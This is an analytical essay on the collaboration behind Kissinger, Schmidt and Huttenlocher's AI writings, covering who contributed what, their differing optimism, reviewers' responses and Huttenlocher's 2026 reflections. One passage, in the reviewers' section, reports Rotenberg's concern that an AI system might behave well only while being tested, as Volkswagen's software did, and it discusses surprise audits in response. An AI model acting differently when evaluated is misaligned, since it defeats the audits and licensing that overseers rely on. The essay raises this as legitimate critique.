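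Kissinger's remarks inside suggest that the joint essay was already taking shape. He was puzzled that some self-driving cars inch forward at traffic lights, and asked where they had learned to do it, since it was not in their instructions. The Tech's reporter pointed out that either programmers had put it in or the cars had learned it from data on human drivers. Kissinger also told Friedman that arms control had depended on openness, which would be very hard to establish with AI, because "the other side's ignorance is one of your best weapons". Both the inching cars and the advantage of an ignorant adversary appeared six months later in "The Metamorphosis".

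Kissinger was therefore using material from the joint essay in public before Huttenlocher had started work at MIT, which suggests that the three men's discussions were well under way by then. This does not show which of them thought of either point.

### Timeline

In the table, "documented" means that a publication, agenda or news report from the time supports the entry. "Recalled" means that one of the three men described it later, and "inferred" means that the date or event follows from other evidence.

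| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| About 2008–09 | Kissinger and Schmidt meet, and Kissinger visits Google | Recalled by Schmidt, with varying dates |
| 2012 | Cornell Tech moves into Google's New York building | Documented |
| Between 2012 and 2017 | Huttenlocher and Schmidt meet and start to discuss AI | Recalled by Huttenlocher; years inferred from the tenancy |
| June 2015 | Kissinger and Schmidt attend the Bilderberg meeting in Austria, with AI on the agenda | Documented |
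| June 2015 | Kissinger hears the talk on Go after Schmidt urges him to stay | Recalled by Kissinger; date inferred |
| After June 2015 | Schmidt sets up the small seminars | Recalled by Kissinger; date inferred |
| 2016 or 2017 | Huttenlocher joins the discussions | Inferred, mainly from "The Metamorphosis" |
| June 2018 | Kissinger publishes "How the Enlightenment Ends" | Documented |
| 21 February 2019 | MIT names Huttenlocher dean | Documented |
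| 28 February 2019 | Kissinger and Schmidt speak at the launch of the MIT college | Documented |
| August 2019 | The three publish "The Metamorphosis", and Huttenlocher starts at MIT | Documented |
| About 2020–21 | The three meet on Sundays to work on the book | Recalled by Kissinger and Huttenlocher; years inferred |
| 2 November 2021 | Little, Brown publishes *The Age of AI* | Documented |

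## Who did what in the joint essay and book

Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher put their three names on all their joint work and described it as one long conversation. Working out who contributed what requires comparing their interviews with their published work.

### The Sunday meetings

Huttenlocher told Newsweek that during the pandemic he, Kissinger and Schmidt talked about AI every Sunday for two or three hours, sometimes four. Kissinger remembered this lasting a year, which would come to between 100 and 200 hours. Huttenlocher said that no one can understand AI alone. He did not claim that they had found the answers, but said that a former secretary of state, a former chief executive and an academic had helped one another ask questions that more people should be asking.

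Kissinger and Schmidt each credited the other with strengths he lacked. Kissinger told the Council on Foreign Relations that he had started out "totally ignorant" of AI. At the same event, Schmidt credited Kissinger, as a historian, with the questions about Kant and Spengler and with what Schmidt called the key point, that AI begins a new epoch. Schmidt also told TIME that AI needed a philosophical framework and that Kissinger could explain this better than he could. Schmidt said the book repeated one idea of his, that people overwhelmed by information would need a computer assistant to pick out what mattered and would then come to depend on it. In these interviews neither man credited Huttenlocher with a particular idea, although Kissinger praised his technical competence.

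By late 2021 the authors could also make each other's arguments. When Schmidt and Huttenlocher spoke at the Computer History Museum that November, Huttenlocher, the computer scientist, talked about the Enlightenment, the First World War and Prohibition, which he cited as a law that failed because people did not share an understanding of the problem. Schmidt talked about the Cold War and repeated a point Kissinger had made at MIT in 2019, that secrecy would make AI harder to contain than nuclear weapons. A remark from the book tour is therefore weak evidence of who first had the idea.

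At least two other people were involved in Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher's *The Age of AI* (2021). The title page adds "with Schuyler Schouten", a credit publishers generally give to someone who helped with the writing. The preface names Meredith Potter as a participant in the meetings, but she is not on the title page. Some of the book's wording may therefore not be Kissinger's, Schmidt's or Huttenlocher's.

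### From Kissinger's essay to "The Metamorphosis"

"The Metamorphosis" offers better evidence than the interviews, because Kissinger had written alone on the same subject, in the same magazine, fourteen months earlier.

The three wrote in The Atlantic that AI had grown out of attempts to solve practical problems, without any overall plan, and that no one could stop it. Older software helped people reason, but AI draws its own conclusions from data and increasingly acts on them. They compared AI to the oracle at Delphi, which gave cryptic messages and left people to interpret them.

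Their first extended example was national security. Nuclear deterrence worked because each side expected the other to retaliate. But if countries use AI to develop weapons and tactics in secret simulations, each has a reason to hide its capabilities, and a frightened one may strike first. The three men suggested that states would need to be able to disconnect an AI system from its network.

The other example was digital assistants such as Amazon's Alexa, which learn their owners' preferences and so could become companions to lonely old people and a child's main source of knowledge. People might come to love devices that cannot love them back. The authors expected such companions to spread further in Japan than in the West, partly because Japan's population is ageing and partly because Shinto holds that objects can have spirits.

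The joint essay nearly reverses Kissinger's earlier position on whether AI sets its own goals. He wrote in 2018 that AI "establishes its own objectives", but in 2019 the three wrote that it "does not have independently developed intent or goals", that it is neither malicious nor kind, and that it performs "well-specified tasks". They did not acknowledge the change, although they had cited the 2018 essay with approval in the preceding paragraph.

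The proposals also became more practical. In place of the commission Kissinger had wanted, the three listed ideas they had discussed:

- requiring a person to take part in high-stakes work such as reading X-rays
- programming digital assistants to refuse philosophical questions
- letting AI practise applying words such as "ethical" and "reasonable" in simulations
- auditing AI, and correcting it when it copies human values badly
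- establishing a field of AI ethics on the model of bioethics

The refusal of philosophical questions now seems the most dated, since chatbots discuss them with anyone who asks. The simulations are more interesting because they offered at least a way to try to define "ethical" and "reasonable". Kissinger had doubted in 2018 that programmers could define either word.

Auditing partly addresses his deepest worry, about results no one can explain. The authors did not say how it would work, but an auditor can give a system many cases, compare its answers with what people would accept, and have its developers correct the differences. This does not require an explanation of how the system reached its answers. However, an audit covers only the cases someone thought to include.

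These changes look like the influence of a computer scientist. Anyone who has trained a learning program knows that a person had to choose the score it is trained to raise. Huttenlocher also publicly argued for auditing, at the Computer History Museum in 2021. Kissinger does not seem to have fully absorbed the correction about goals. In December 2021 he was still telling the Council on Foreign Relations about entities that "think autonomously towards goals that you cannot predict", so the new wording probably came from one of his co-authors.

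It could have come from either of them. Schmidt told the same Council audience that people decide what today's AI works on. He thought computers would begin to set their own objectives in about fifteen years. He had not kept the mistake out of Kissinger's 2018 essay, but he may have read more carefully once his own name was on the text. Huttenlocher's 2021 remarks show that he supported auditing, but they aren't evidence that he introduced the idea.

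Whoever made the correction missed Kissinger's earlier mistake about systems in constant flux. The three repeated it when they wrote that AI "modifies itself as it acquires and analyzes data".

### The chapters of *The Age of AI*

*The Age of AI* (2021) has seven chapters. No record of the drafting is known, so the matches below between authors and chapters are inferences from the authors' careers.

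| Chapter | Closest match | Reason | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Where We Are | No one author | Introduces the whole argument | |
| 2. How We Got Here: Technology and Human Thought | Kissinger | Covers the history of ideas, as his 2018 essay did | |
| 3. From Turing to Today, and Beyond | Huttenlocher | Covers his own field | Schmidt is also a trained computer scientist |
| 4. Global Network Platforms | Schmidt | He ran Google | Huttenlocher had studied online communities and joined Amazon's board |
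| 5. Security and World Order | Kissinger | Covers strategy and arms control | Schmidt chaired the national commission on AI and security |
| 6. AI and Human Identity | No one author | All three discussed it in interviews | Kissinger felt most strongly about it |
| 7. AI and the Future | No one author | Draws the argument together | |

The authorship of the security chapter may be the least certain, though it seems the easiest to assign. Both Kissinger and Schmidt had advised America's armed forces, according to The Economist's review, *Artificial intelligence*. Schmidt told TIME that his favourite example of the dangers was a weapon that launches automatically based on its own analysis, and he wanted countries to agree on limits to how fast such systems run. All three men also signed a Newsweek article on military brinkmanship.

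Huttenlocher has a better claim to the third chapter. According to the MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab's *Daniel Huttenlocher*, his recent work has been about how to understand AI better. He told Newsweek that AI is hard to explain even at MIT. Anyone can see it translate a text or win a game, but it is hard to know how it works or when it will work. A chapter on machine learning has to explain this to a general reader, as Huttenlocher had to explain it to Kissinger every Sunday.

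### How optimistic each man was

At the end of "The Metamorphosis," Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher admitted that they differed in how optimistic they were about AI, but they did not explain their differences. Their interviews from late 2021 give some idea of them.

Kissinger was the most worried, as he told TIME, though he opposed any attempt to get rid of AI. He told the Council he worried most that people would leave the final, conceptual thinking to machines. He believed that much of human achievement had come from people who grappled with a problem for years and tried even improbable solutions, and he feared that quick answers would end this.

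Schmidt sounded much more hopeful. When Newsweek asked whether fears of an AI takeover had any basis, he replied, "No, there isn't." He expected AI to personalise teaching, improve climate models and help with mental illness and addiction. But he admitted to TIME that he had never expected governments to use the internet to interfere in elections, and that he had helped to build platforms that were sometimes too fast for people to understand.

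Huttenlocher's position was probably closer to Schmidt's. He told Newsweek that AI raises existential questions but that these "need not be existential crises", because people can still guide it. He looked forward to earlier cancer diagnoses and better translation. He said less than the other two about what might go wrong, so his position is the hardest to judge.

### What reviewers made of the partnership

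Several reviewers thought they could hear different voices in the book. The Nation's *Intelligence, Artificial and Otherwise* described both the book and Kissinger and Schmidt's talk at the Council as "a strange amalgam" of Schmidt's enthusiasm for technology and Kissinger's gloom. Its reviewer thought the authors had accepted the industry's claims too readily. For example, they made much of the language model GPT-3, but editors had assembled its credible newspaper article from the best parts of eight attempts.

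Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy thought Kissinger had lost the argument to his co-authors. In *Artificial Intelligence and Galileo’s Telescope* (2021), a review for Issues in Science and Technology, he praised the 2018 essay for warning that AI would make faster and bigger mistakes than people do, and complained that the book contained no such warning. The Nation's reviewer mostly agreed but pointed out that Kissinger's gloom sometimes shows in the book.

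Rotenberg's main charge was that the authors treated the spread of AI as inevitable. He quoted their warning that opponents of AI would "merely cede the future" to braver people. The three had used almost the same sentence in "The Metamorphosis" in 2019. Rotenberg also objected to their claim that once AI does a task better than people, failing to use it "may appear increasingly as perverse or even negligent", but he quoted this less fairly, leaving out the words "at least as an adjunct to human efforts". The Nation quoted the sentence in full. With those words restored, the authors are making a much milder demand, that AI assist people.

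Rotenberg's stronger objection was to the book's practical advice to license AI systems that had proved their proficiency. He argued that a clever system might behave well only while being tested, as Volkswagen's cars did when their software detected an emissions test. The same objection applies to the audits that Huttenlocher supported. Auditors can reduce the problem by testing without warning and checking how a system behaves in ordinary use, but this is harder than giving it a formal test.

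Others found the book too elementary. Publishers Weekly's *The Age of A.I* (2021) called it a "stolid and unimaginative primer" that kept returning to AlphaZero and the antibiotic halicin. Its reviewer thought the authors raised good questions about geopolitics, such as whether European countries should use American or Chinese platforms, but covered daily life only superficially. Glenn (2023), reviewing the book for the US Army War College, also singled out the material on national security. He found little else that would be new to experts, but thought the book was an effective short primer. Sutherlin (2023) was harsher in Joint Force Quarterly, writing that these "heavyweights" had stumbled.

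Joseph Nye thought much more highly of the book. In Project Syndicate, he called it fascinating and took its warning about human reason seriously. Nye was a scholar of international relations who had served in government, so he was close to the kind of reader Kissinger had in mind.

Huttenlocher, Kissinger and Schmidt justified their partnership by arguing that AI affects too many parts of life for any one profession to judge it. In their 2021 Wall Street Journal article, they wanted to bring in experts on medicine, agriculture, psychology and other fields. Schmidt said on a PBS programme, according to MIT News, that the only way to sort the issues out was to "widen the discussion aperture". By this standard their group was fairly narrow: a statesman and two computer scientists, all of whom had run large institutions. This may be why Rotenberg found them so weak on bias in hiring, housing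 and criminal sentencing. They answered that bias "besets all aspects of society", which is true but does little to help people whom an algorithm has turned down for a job.

### Huttenlocher's view in 2026

On 21 April 2026 Huttenlocher spoke at MIT Technology Review's EmTech AI conference, in a session called *Hallucinations, Hype, and the Realities of AI* (2026). When the interviewer asked what he would change in the book, he answered, "I'd change very little," according to MIT's transcript. He said he would mainly add examples, because AI had since given people many more chances to see the book's central point, that machine intelligence differs from human intelligence even when it uses our language.

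He recalled that the paperback of *The Age of AI*, which came out about a year after the hardback, had a foreword that "talked a little bit about ChatGPT". But Back Bay Books put the paperback on sale on 1 November 2022, and OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until 30 November. The publisher lists the paperback at 288 pages and the 2021 e-book at 272, so there may have been room for new material, but it mentions no foreword. A later printing may have added one, or the foreword may have been about an earlier model. He may also have been thinking of the trio's later essay on ChatGPT in *The Wall Street Journal*.

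Most of the interview was about getting people and machines to work together. Huttenlocher traced MIT's interest in this to the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider, who taught there in the 1960s. Huttenlocher argued that Alan Turing's test had pushed the field in another direction by focusing on whether a machine could pass for a person. Developers still mostly measure what a model can do by itself. He wanted them to measure how much better a person and an AI do together than either does alone, and admitted that this is harder even to set up.

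His best example was programming. With the new coding tools, he said, six good engineers can do in a few weeks what might once have taken fifty people six months or a year. But the engineers have to understand the design of the whole system, and he thought people who had trained mainly to write code had worse prospects.

Kissinger and Schmidt had also talked about collaboration in 2021. Kissinger told Newsweek that people would have to collaborate with machines, and Schmidt said that people should partner with AI instead of resisting it or deferring to it. Huttenlocher's contribution in 2026 was to treat collaboration as an engineering problem that researchers could measure.

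Chess, the trio's favourite example, is a reason for caution. In the 2000s a strong player with a computer could beat a computer alone, but as the programs improved, the human partner had less to add. Huttenlocher thinks people will keep an advantage elsewhere because they know what their decisions mean for their families and colleagues. He told the audience that this difference comes from how machines learn and will last forever. That prediction is bold, though more plausible for a doctor's decisions than for a chess player's.

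He also returned to Kissinger's old worry about results that no one can explain, but he asked for less than Kissinger had. He wanted AI's work to be "legible", so that a colleague could get some idea of what the system had been doing, even without a full explanation or justification. Programmers look for a subtle bug by imagining what the person who wrote the code was thinking. Code from an AI has no such person behind it, and some senior engineers had told him that they throw it out and have a human rewrite it.
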